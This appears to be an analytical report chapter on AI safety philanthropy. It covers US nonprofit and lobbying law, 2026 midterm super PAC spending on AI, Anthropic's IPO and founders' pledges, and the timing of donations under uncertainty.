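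Most American nonprofits in AI safety have 501(c)(3) status, which lets donors deduct gifts to them from taxable income. In return, they may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and they can lose their tax exemption if they do. They may do a limited amount of lobbying.

Many charities opt into a formula that limits their yearly lobbying spending to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their budget, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity with a $2 million budget can spend $250,000 a year on lobbying, and one with a $17 million budget reaches the $1 million limit. Charities can use only a quarter of their allowance to urge the public to contact legislators.

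Under the formula, lobbying means only taking a position on specific legislation. A charity can therefore explain AI risks to congressional staff, or press a government agency about a regulation, without using any of its lobbying allowance.

A 501(c)(4) organisation must mainly promote social welfare, but it can do this entirely through lobbying. It can also take part in elections, as long as that isn't its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it doesn't have to name them publicly. Some groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity, works with a 501(c)(4) called the CAIS Action Fund.

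A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, is a 501(c)(3) that usually gets its money from one family or company. It can't pay for election campaigns, and it owes a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. It can give a 501(c)(4) money for a charitable project, such as non-partisan public education, but must then track how the group spends it. Many foundations avoid this extra work by funding only charities. They can still give unrestricted money to a charity that lobbies within its legal limits.

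A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when money goes in and later suggests where to send it. Because the money already belongs to a charity, it can't pay for election work, and many of the charities that run these accounts won't send it to a 501(c)(4). Donors who want to pay for lobbying therefore have to decide before they put money in the account.

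Political action committees (PACs) exist to influence elections. An ordinary PAC can give money to candidates, but nobody may give it more than $5,000 a year. A super PAC can take unlimited sums from people, companies and 501(c)(4)s, but it can't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| Body | Lobbying | Elections | Deduction for donors | Money from private foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
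| 501(c)(3) charity | Up to $1M a year under the formula | None | Yes | Yes, if not earmarked for lobbying |
| 501(c)(4) | No limit | Yes, but not as its main activity | No | Only for charitable projects, with tracking |
| Ordinary PAC | Not its purpose | Gives to candidates, within limits | No | No |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited independent spending | No | No |

Super PACs have to disclose their donors, but when a 501(c)(4) gives to one, the public usually sees only the 501(c)(4)'s name. For example, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $20.74 million raised by the end of September 2026 by Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats who favour AI safeguards. About $15.4 million of that came from its parent 501(c)(4), Public First Action, and $4.05 million from a sister super PAC, so related organisations gave 94 percent of the money.

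The law explains only part of the gap between research and advocacy. It restricts Good Ventures, but Moskovitz and Tuna could give their own money to a 501(c)(4) and lose only the tax deduction. Charities can also legally do a good deal of lobbying. Ten charities with budgets of $17 million each could together spend $10 million a year on lobbying, 32 times what the CAIS Action Fund spent on it in 2025.

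### The case for moving gifts to lobbying groups

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the field's donors discuss their giving, urged individuals to give to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups instead of research charities. Its author argued that research had plenty of money while advocacy was badly underfunded. The CAIS Action Fund, which the author called the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying that year, about 340 times as much.

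That comparison exaggerates the industry's advantage. The $105 million covers everything these companies lobbied about, including taxes, competition law and privacy. Lobbyists list the subjects they worked on in their reports but don't divide the spending among them, so nobody can work out how much went on AI. OpenAI is a better comparison because AI is its whole business. The $2.99 million it spent in 2025, up from $260,000 in 2023, is just under ten times the CAIS Action Fund's total.

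The figure for the safety side is also too low because it counts only one group. It leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4), which had a larger team working on AI policy. The industry probably did outspend its critics by a wide margin, but the figures don't show how wide.

There seem to be no comparable dollar totals for 2026 yet. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* counts 307 lobbyists hired in the first quarter by a group of technology companies that includes OpenAI. Many of them presumably work on other subjects too, so this count has the same weakness as the $105 million.

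The post's author also took recent defeats as evidence that lobbying works. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 after heavy industry lobbying. Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times its 2024 total, and Congress dropped a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries such as China. This doesn't prove that lobbying decided either case. Small groups have also won against the industry. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, a later California AI safety bill that became law, while it was still looking for 2026 funding.

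The post's weakest figure was its count of policy grants. The author found only three among the 158 grants for 2025 on Coefficient Giving's main AI list, but a commenter quickly named five more above $1 million, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The author had searched for the word "policy" and admitted that the method was not robust, but pointed out that all five recipients seemed to be 501(c)(3)s.

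Another commenter thought the tax categories were a distraction. MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI US all do advocacy as 501(c)(3)s, and the commenter believed all of them except perhaps MIRI were short of money too. If so, the law can't be the main obstacle, because foundations are free to support these groups, and big funders must have had other reasons for staying away. The post's author still expected the shortage to be worst among 501(c)(4)s, which is plausible, but nobody in the exchange had figures comparing the two kinds of advocacy group.

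### What the lost tax deduction costs

The post proposes that donors give a 501(c)(4) a smaller sum that costs them as much as a deductible gift would have. Its main example is someone with an income of $5 million who plans to give $1 million to a research charity. Since the start of 2026, American donors get no deduction for the first 0.5 percent of their income that they give, which is $25,000 here. The other $975,000 is deductible, and the richest taxpayers now save at most 35 cents in federal tax per dollar deducted. This donor saves $341,250, so the $1 million gift costs $658,750 after tax.

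The arithmetic is correct, and a gift of $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) would cost the donor the same as the larger gift to the charity. But the advocacy group would receive 34 percent less than the charity, so the switch does more good only if a dollar of advocacy achieves at least 1.52 times as much as a dollar of research.

| Donor | Gift to a charity | Tax saved | Gift of equal cost to a 501(c)(4) | Advantage per dollar that advocacy needs |
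|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $5M | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 times |
| The same, with state tax relief worth 10% of the gift | $1,000,000 | $441,250 | $558,750 | 1.79 times |
| Income of $3M, no other giving | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | None |
| Income of $3M, after $15,000 of other giving | $15,000 | $5,250 | $9,750 | 1.54 times |

The third row is another of the post's examples, an Anthropic engineer who gets no deduction because the whole gift falls below the 0.5 percent floor. But the floor applies to a donor's total giving for the year, so if the engineer has already given $15,000 to other charities, the next gift is fully deductible and the advantage of a 501(c)(4) shrinks. All these figures are for cash. Many AI company employees would give shares, and the post's author warns that capital gains tax then complicates the calculation.

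A reader of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025) asks whether 501(c)(4)s are really more than 50 percent better than charities. Eevee replies that they don't have to use money more effectively. Foundations can easily fill a charity's funding gap but not a 501(c)(4)'s, so an individual's gift to a charity may only replace money that a foundation would have given. Many Americans, including some with six-figure incomes, also take the standard deduction and would save no tax by giving to a charity.

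### Reputation and the people who choose grants

Coefficient Giving can support 501(c)(4)s, and in August 2024 it recommended $3 million for one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works with both parties. But political grants attract attention. A government relations professional wrote that opponents had run an effective campaign tying advocacy groups to their funders, which made it riskier for prominent donors to fund federal policy work. David Sacks made a similar attack on the field's donors.

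A donor's name can also hurt the recipient. The 2026 post gives the example of Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate whom Sam Bankman-Fried backed in 2022. The author thinks this support almost certainly reduced Flynn's chances. That is only an opinion about one race, but it shows why a funder might stay out of politics for the cause's sake as well as its own.

Some advocates suspect that the real reason political advocacy receives less than research is that donors have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn's giving is evidence against this. He has a stake in Anthropic, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he helps fund, has supported several groups that want to slow AI development.

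Jason Green-Lowe blames the gap on grantmakers' backgrounds. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that closed in 2025 for lack of money. He counted four academic-style thinkers for each political advocate on the field's grantmaking teams, and estimated that US AI governance employed three researchers for each advocate. He argues that people who have spent their careers in research more easily see the merits of a research proposal, and may be friendly with the applicants.

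The explanation is plausible, but the ratio alone can't confirm it, because funders who had already decided that research was the better investment would also have hired people who understood research. Green-Lowe also has an interest in the matter, since these teams declined to keep his organisation going.

His more practical complaint was that funders never told him what they wanted. He still doesn't know how many bills they thought his centre should have changed for $2 million, or how many meetings it should have held. He says he might have turned the money down if he had known their expectations in 2023. He would like funders to publish scoring rules like those he used for grants to homelessness services, where a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

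Scoring rules work well for apartments because funders want the apartments themselves. Meetings with congressional staff are only a means to an end, and awarding points for them would encourage groups to hold meetings whether or not they were useful. Green-Lowe would let funders override the scores if they explained why, which would help. Even without scores, funders could tell applicants in advance which outcomes would count as success and which would end their support.

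### How the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws and talked openly about catastrophic risk when many other groups preferred gentler language. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted smaller bills on subjects such as cybersecurity and whistleblower protection.

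In two years the centre's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including one that gave a safety office wider powers. The centre also endorsed about a dozen bills, and it was the only listed endorser of one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A former employee who wrote an account of the closure says nobody really knows how much this work achieved. Congress didn't adopt the licensing system, but the centre had also been trying to build relationships that would help it later, and it closed before anyone could find out whether they would.

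The centre also made serious mistakes. According to the former employee, it hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. It had to reorganise, and some staff were still in the wrong jobs afterwards. The leaders disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early.

While writing the account, the former employee talked to several people who knew the funders' thinking. They said the centre's own failings explained its difficulties better than any general dislike of advocacy, and the former employee came to give those failings more weight. None of these people said the centre had done more harm than good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once, and every funder seems to have at least briefly looked at its proposals.

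So the closure is weak evidence of bias against advocacy. A research group with the same problems might also have lost its funding. But research funders often forgive a weak first year, and no other group took over the centre's work after it closed. In 2025 the former employee knew of no other advocacy group developing federal legislation as ambitious as the licensing proposal. If funders had objected only to how this organisation was run, one might have expected them to look for better people to do the same work, as Coefficient Giving now does in other areas.

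### Risks that research doesn't have

A failed research project usually wastes money and a few years of someone's time, but failed advocacy can do lasting damage. It might turn AI safety into a cause that one party supports and the other opposes on principle, or produce a bad law that stays in force for decades, since Congress rarely repeals a law completely. Funders can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence about an advocacy group's leaders than about a researcher.

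Advocates also compete for limited attention. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is right, one poor half-hour meeting could use up all of that time. But a good meeting can lead an office to spend more time on AI. Representative Bill Foster spoke at an event where the Center for AI Policy showed staffers some of the risks of AI, and has since attended other events on AI safety.

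It is hard for donors to tell who is good at political advocacy, because much lobbying happens in private and officials who change their minds seldom explain why. One donor preferred ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, to other lobbying groups, partly because it writes a lot about what it does. That is a sensible way to choose when there is little other evidence, but it favours groups that publish over quieter groups that may be more effective.

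People who share worries about AI can disagree about whether a group helps at all. PauseAI US has organised more than 15 local groups and over 100 meetings with policymakers in support of a treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported PauseAI, but one person in the field thought PauseAI's work was probably harmful on balance and said so publicly to discourage donations.

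The logarithmic model from earlier, in which the next dollar is worth k (the promise of the work) divided by current spending, can account for this kind of doubt. Suppose advocacy received $20 million in 2025 and the rest of the field received $780 million. If k were the same for both, the next dollar would be worth 39 times as much in advocacy as elsewhere. If k were only a tenth as large for advocacy, the next dollar there would still be worth almost four times as much. But k can be negative for work that backfires, and then low spending is not a reason to spend more. Donors should therefore give low spending much weight only if they are fairly sure advocacy helps, and almost none otherwise.

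Supporters of advocacy reply that AI would become a political issue whatever the safety field did, so staying out would only leave the argument to others. The 2026 elections suggest they were right.

### Election spending in 2026

Two networks led the spending on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which followed a few months later, wants stronger safeguards. Each has a super PAC for Democrats, another for Republicans and an affiliated 501(c)(4).

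| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, with $75M in all | Anthropic, with $40M that can't go to elections |
| Money raised | $80.8M by its super PACs | Over $100M by its 501(c)(4) |
| Spent on candidates | $37.6M | About $26M or more |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2M against | $15.0M for |

The Leading the Future figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which notes that the network's own 501(c)(4) doesn't report its donors. The network may therefore have more money than the table shows. The Public First spending figure is the sum of $18.5 million for the Democratic super PAC, from Transformer's December count, and $7.4 million for the Republican one, from Citation Needed's *Public First*. The total is probably a little low because the Republican figure dates from before the election.

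In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million to Public First Action. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days (Axios, 2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing the total to over $100 million, five times the estimate for all direct advocacy in 2025.

Both of Anthropic's gifts are restricted to public education and policy work and can't fund efforts to influence elections. A restricted gift can still help with elections indirectly. If a group had planned to spend $20 million of its general funds on education, a $20 million gift for education frees that money for campaigns. And since a 501(c)(4) can't make elections its main activity, a larger education budget lets it spend more on elections without breaking that rule. The public filings don't show whether this happened at Public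 First Action. Anthropic's employees can also give as individuals. Citation Needed lists about $3.2 million from them to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

For a while, the safety side spent more on elections than its opponents. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that "pro-safety" super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the year's races, compared with $22 million for "pro-innovation" ones. Those totals include groups outside the Leading the Future and Public First networks. By the end of the year, Leading the Future had spent about one and a half times as much as Public First, a much smaller gap than the one in lobbying.

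These totals leave out some of the industry's money. According to the Reform Compass' 2026 post, Meta has put more than $65 million into at least four super PACs of its own to elect AI-friendly state officials. Innovation Council Action, a group backed by Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). As a 501(c)(4), it files under different rules from a super PAC.

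### What the election money bought

The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates advanced AI. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Before the race, some donors had high hopes for this kind of spending. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, wrote under Eevee's post that certain politicians and PACs seemed five times as impactful as the best 501(c)(4)s, but he gave no public calculation. If the $15 million from Public First raised Bores's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, donors would have paid $150 million per additional expected victory. The benefit of each victory would be only the difference between having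 Bores in office and having the person who would otherwise win, which may be small if Lasher also supports AI safety.

A single defeat doesn't show that the bet was bad. The money may have shown other politicians that somebody would defend them if they took on the industry, and Lasher may have talked about AI safety partly because the race drew so much attention to it. Stein-Perlman also recommended gifts of $20,000 or more to specific candidates and PACs, and an early gift to a campaign may do far more than the last million dollars of television advertising.

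Some of each side's political spending also cancelled out the other's. Spending by one side can prompt more from the other. Public First's organisers attributed their June surge in donations to anger at the industry's super PACs. Research funding seldom provokes such a response, since a grant to study AI deception doesn't lead a rival to pay for making the problem harder. An additional dollar for advocacy may be worth less than a donor expects if opponents respond to it, or more if it stops them from winning unopposed.

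A super PAC's win rate is weak evidence that its spending worked, because it can easily raise that rate by backing likely winners. At one point in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that AI alone was not clearly deciding races.

The industry's spending seems to have provoked the kind of opposition that cautious funders fear. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent more on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina than in any other competitive general election race, but she lost to a Democrat who called her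 "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

This helped candidates who wanted to restrain the industry, but it isn't clear that it helped AI safety. Voters were angry mainly about data centres and jobs. A politician can satisfy them by blocking a data centre while doing nothing about the testing of dangerous models. Advocates still have to turn a general dislike of AI into support for particular laws, which takes skilled people as well as advertising money.

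### Which advocacy is still short of money

The claim that advocacy is severely short of money was reasonable for 2025 but is too broad now. Public First Action alone has raised more than many research groups with very large grants. With $100 million for advocacy and $1.5 billion for the rest of the field, the earlier calculation gives the next dollar for advocacy 15 times the value of a dollar elsewhere if both have the same k, down from 39 times the year before. Advocacy still looks neglected to someone who thinks it works, but much less than it did a year earlier.

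Funding shortages varied among the smaller advocacy groups. In late 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had large grants, and Stein-Perlman believed that the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on the security risks of superhuman AI, had enough money for most of 2026. The CAIS Action Fund and PauseAI US were still looking for donors.

Established funders have also moved into policy, but mostly into work that a charity can do. Examples are the middle-power projects that Astralis and Macroscopic support and FAR.AI's new technical governance division. None of this directly helps a group that mainly lobbies. The Long-Term Future Fund, now closed, seems never to have supported a 501(c)(4).

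*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, one donor's account of choosing where to give, argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research on existential risk from AI. That probably remains true of groups that want to halt or greatly slow AI development. Anthropic supports stricter rules but is building more powerful models, so it is unlikely to fund a campaign to halt development. Foundations worried about their reputations are also likely to prefer milder proposals.

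A shortage of experienced people may also limit these groups. Most AI safety advocates have at least ten years of experience, and in 2025 the former Center for AI Policy employee knew of no fellowship that trained people for advocacy specifically, compared with more than ten for research. But a British lobbyist with five or six years of experience and good government contacts wrote under the 2026 post that there were almost no jobs in AI safety to apply for. One person's search is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if advocacy groups lacked the money to hire. ControlAI was seeking $50 million in 2026 and accepting only gifts of at least $100,000, so a donor with $20,000 for advocacy would have had to give to another group.

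## Whether to spend before or after the expected windfall

A donor who has chosen an advocacy group or a research lab still has to decide whether to give now or later, which depends on how much others are about to give. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and KQED put the company's value at a record $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and nonprofits in many fields are preparing for a wave of donations.

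### How much of the money is available

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and fell to about $88 by the end of the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The company has about 13.4 billion shares, which makes it worth $1.5 trillion at the opening price and $1.1 trillion at the $83 offer price.

The seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. KQED values this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. It would have been worth about $150 billion at the opening price and $119 billion a day later, a drop of some $31 billion. That drop is about 20 times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. The pledge seems to have no public timetable or list of causes.

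The listing itself turned very little of this wealth into cash. The listing and a private sale held alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, but only about $2 billion went to existing shareholders (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic keeps nearly all the rest for computing and other business costs.

Employees can already sell some of their shares. On the first day of trading, directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price. But many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Sales restrictions end for another 1.3 billion shares in four steps between December 15 and February 2, and for 1.7 billion more soon after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. These later blocks include a class of shares that Amazon and Google hold, so a large part of the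 money won't go to charity.

Anthropic matches employees' donations with its own shares. It gave three dollars for each dollar that early hires donated, and about half of its staff take part in donation matching, according to the Axios article *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). At that rate, an early hire's $1 million gift could send $4 million to charity. Some of this money will probably go into donor-advised funds, where it can stay for years before anyone makes a grant.

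Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5 percent of the company's shares, worth about $56 billion at the offer price, to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. A rise of that size could therefore increase the fund's stake from 5 to 7 percent and more than double its worth. The fund can't use these shares for lobbying or political giving. According to the announcement, it might pay for help for workers who lose out to AI, for example, while Anthropic's research on AI safety will mostly stay inside the company.

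The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion in October, when the company was not yet publicly traded. The $250 million the foundation may give through its AI resilience program in 2026 is 0.2 percent of that. If it gave away 5 percent of the stake each year, it would spend $6.5 billion a year, more than four times what all philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety this year.

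| Source | Pledged or held | What the owner can sell | Grants | Reserved for outside AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112B | Not part of the first-day release | No public total | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $56B | Still needed stockholder approval in October | None announced | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic's employees | No public total | Up to $26B on the first day, including directors and former staff | No public total | Each donor decides |
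| OpenAI Foundation | About $130B | OpenAI was unlisted in October | About $250M for AI resilience in 2026 | Part of the $250M |

Forecasts of the total giving are large but cover every cause. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects about $40 billion, but Stan notes that this is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. If 2 percent of $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $740 million a year, about half of its 2026 total. If 10 percent did, its funding would more than triple. People outside the donors' circle have little basis for judging which share is more likely. At least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children,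 so some of the founders' money will probably go to causes unrelated to AI.

Past fortunes also give some reason to doubt the expected windfall. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give everything away, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than their predecessors did.

### Kaufman's argument for giving early

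A year before the listing, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect pandemics, was considering donating some of his savings as well as the half of his income he normally gives. Kaufman (2025) wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that many Anthropic employees share his outlook on charity, so the organisations he most wanted to support might soon have more money than they could use.

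In one example, a donor has $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. The donor can give it all now or give $100,000 in each year. The two options differ only in the second $100,000, which would raise either this year's budget from $1.1 million to $1.2 million (9 percent) or next year's from $10 million to $10.1 million (1 percent). Under logarithmic returns, equal percentage increases do equal good, so the second $100,000 would do about nine times as much good this year.

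The advantage of giving now shrinks quickly if the windfall may not arrive. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of arriving, and that without it other donors will again give $1 million next year. Kaufman's $100,000, if given next year, would add 1 percent to that year's budget with the windfall and 10 percent without it, for an average of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. Giving now adds 9 percent, only about twice as much.

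| Chance of the windfall | Value of giving now, compared with next year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times |
| 60% | 2.0 times |
| 30% | 1.2 times |
| 0% | 0.9 times |

The first figure in the table is slightly below nine because the table uses exact logarithms. Even a 10 percent chance that the windfall doesn't arrive removes almost half the advantage of spending now, because money saved for next year does by far the most good in that case.

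Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, or that its employees might want to fund other things. He also thought the percentages left out a benefit of early money. Organisations take time to grow, so a gift that helps one prepare for later donations can be especially valuable. For example, a charity that hires a research manager for $200,000 this year may be able to supervise four more researchers next year. At $300,000 each, it could then put $1.2 million of the windfall to good use.

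GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing for the expected donations before they arrive. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so it increased its investment this year in a supply chain that can provide many more phones. If the donations don't come, it will have built some of that capacity too early.

So far, events have partly supported Kaufman. When he wrote, a prediction market put the median date for Anthropic's listing at June 2027, and one commenter thought there was a 50 percent chance it would never happen. The company listed seven months before the market's date, at well over three times the $300 billion valuation Kaufman used. Philanthropic funding for AI safety also grew about 2.65-fold in 2026, so under logarithmic returns a dollar given in 2025 did about 2.65 times as much good as one given this year. But most of that growth came from Coefficient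 Giving, and most of the Anthropic money has yet to arrive.

Another commenter doubted that the advantage could be very large. Big funders can see a windfall coming too, and they should spend sooner until a dollar does about as much good in one year as in the next. Coefficient Giving seems to be doing this. Berger said in July that it could expand considerably, partly because it wanted to spend sooner in response to the coming money. A small donor gains less from giving early as Coefficient Giving shifts more of its spending to earlier years.

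For AI safety as a whole, the advantage of giving in 2026 is now much smaller than a factor of nine or even two. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that yearly funding doubles from $1.5 billion to $3 billion, and that otherwise it stays the same. A dollar is then worth about 1.4 times as much now as after the windfall. The figure will be higher for groups that new donors are likely to favour. One commenter on Kaufman's post expected a lot of new money for mechanistic interpretability and none for PauseAI. On that forecast, a PauseAI supporter gains no such advantage by giving early. The same may be true for many 501(c)(4) lobbying groups, because Anthropic employees have pledged much of their equity to charities.

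### Reasons to wait

A donor who waits can invest the money in the meantime. Let S be the field's yearly spending and k the promise of its work, so that a dollar given now does k/S units of good. If the dollar grows by a factor G before the donor gives it, and S and k become S′ and k′, it will do G × k′/S′ units of good. Waiting is better if G × k′/k is greater than S′/S. If k stays the same, waiting is better only if the donor's investments grow faster than the field's spending.

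An ordinary investor who earns 7 percent a year can't meet that condition when the field's funding doubles, but an Anthropic employee might. The company was worth about $300 billion when Kaufman wrote and $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Ignoring dilution from new shares, $100,000 of stock would have grown to about $370,000 a year later. Since AI safety funding grew by a factor of 2.65, giving $370,000 then would do about 1.4 times as much good as giving $100,000 would have done in 2025. The employee couldn't have known this in advance, and concentrated wealth can fall just as fast. Still, Kaufman's advice suits donors with ordinary savings better than it suits the Anthropic employees whose donations he was trying to get ahead of.

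Waiting also gives donors time to learn. By 2028, for instance, they should know whether Resolution has hired good researchers and whether Epoch AI's output has grown along with its budget. This information helps donors only if it could change which groups they support.

The economist Philip Trammell makes a longer-term argument for saving. As one commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* summarises it, we probably don't live at the most important time in history, and it is good to save money for whenever that time comes. The commenter thinks much of the FTX money might have gone into savings if people had listened. This is doubtful support for the argument, because charities that had saved their FTX grants were the most likely to have to return them. The argument also has little force for anyone who thinks the next few years are unusually important, as many AI safety donors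 do.

Some groups can't use more money yet. If a lab has no one to supervise new researchers until next summer, a gift today will go unspent until then. The donor could instead keep the money and stay free to give it to another group. The lab may still prefer to have it now, because it could then offer people jobs more confidently.

Tax rules encourage employees to spread out their gifts. A commenter on Kaufman's post said he would give only as much each year as he could deduct, which for gifts of shares is 30 percent of income. A donor with an income of $5 million could deduct $1.5 million a year, so giving away $10 million of shares this way would take about seven years. Donors can carry unused deductions forward, which weakens the incentive. Even so, the windfall may arrive over many years instead of all at once, which would give grantees more time to grow.

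### Short timelines and the case for haste

If very capable AI arrives soon, money given later may come too late. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called the moment uniquely good for new funders, partly because many experts expected AI to become smarter than people within a decade. It also described efforts to reduce the risks as "profoundly underfunded". After a year in which the field's funding more than doubled, the underfunding argument is weaker than it was in October 2025, but the timing argument doesn't depend on how much money there is.

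Suppose there is a chance h that AI reaches a point within a year where safety work can no longer help. The expected value of k then falls to k × (1 − h). The table compares giving now with waiting one year for three values of h. A figure above 1 favours giving now.

| Case | h = 5% | h = 20% | h = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's funding stays flat; investments gain 7% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Field's funding doubles; investments gain 7% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
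| Field's funding doubles; donor's AI shares triple | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A donor who sees little risk in the next year and expects funding to stay flat has no strong reason to hurry. A donor whose shares are about to triple should wait unless the danger is very close, but few people can reliably predict such a gain.

Even if timelines are short, waiting can be better than spending now, because safety work may become more useful as the danger approaches. Researchers in 2027 will be able to study more capable models and use better AI agents. Suppose a dollar of research would do twice as much good next year if it still came in time. With flat funding and no investment gains, waiting is then better unless h, the chance that the research comes too late, is above 50 percent.

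The answer also depends on how long the funded work takes to produce results. A training program that starts today may not produce experienced researchers until 2028 or later, so a donor with short timelines should fund it immediately or not at all. The same donor can wait to pay for computing, since a lab can buy more of it within weeks. New organisations are more like training programs, because they need time to hire and more money later can't make up for starting a year late.

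### If AI shares fall

Many of the field's donors have fortunes that depend on AI, so a fall in AI share prices could cut their giving at the same time. In October 2026, Chen listed questions for a strategy summit, and the first was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies were to lose perhaps 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years.

The people who commented on his draft disagreed. One, who was generally optimistic about AI companies, thought the chance was "not that low". This commenter said Claude had put it at 10 percent, but their own guess would have been higher. Another said that AI systems now forecast better than people do, so one could ask them. Commenters on Kaufman's post in 2025 had disagreed even more. One thought there was about a 95 percent chance that AI was in a bubble, and another didn't trust anybody that confident.

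They also disagreed about how much a crash would matter. One of Chen's commenters suggested that it might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That would be right if share prices fell because progress had slowed, since the danger would be further off and the field would have more time to rebuild. But AI companies could also lose most of their value while AI kept improving, which would leave the field with less money and no extra time. This could happen if competition drove down the prices they charge or, in Chen's example, if the government shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model.

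Suppose a crash halves the field's funding but AI keeps advancing. Each remaining dollar then does twice as much good as before. A donor whose wealth was in AI shares and fell by 80 percent has a fifth as many dollars, and can do two fifths as much good as before. A donor who had the same wealth in government bonds can do twice as much good. Donors who hold AI shares and care about AI safety therefore have good reason to sell some of those shares when they can, even if they expect the price to rise. Moving the money into other companies' shares may not protect it much. According to one of Chen's commenters, some Anthropic employees think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, though the commenter wasn't sure they were right.

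The lock-up makes it harder for employees to sell, so they carry the risk until their shares become available. Many can then sell at about the same time, which could push the price down further, according to MarketWatch. But investors have known the release dates since the prospectus came out, so today's price may already reflect some of the expected sales.

A crash wouldn't necessarily leave the founders short of money to give. At 80 percent below the offer price, their pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, almost 15 times philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026. The greater danger is to groups that have already hired people, counting on money their donors expected to have. Moskovitz, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation supply roughly two thirds of this year's funding. If all three halved their giving, the field would lose about a third of its funding even if no other donor cut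 back.

Whether a cautious donor should hold money back for a crash depends on how likely one is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crash that halves the field's funding, and otherwise the windfall doubles it. A dollar kept in safe investments would be worth twice as much as today after a crash and half as much after the windfall. That averages 0.65 of its present value, so it is better to give now. If the chance of a crash is 30 percent, the average rises to 0.95, and the donor might as well keep some money in reserve.

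### Protecting a growing payroll

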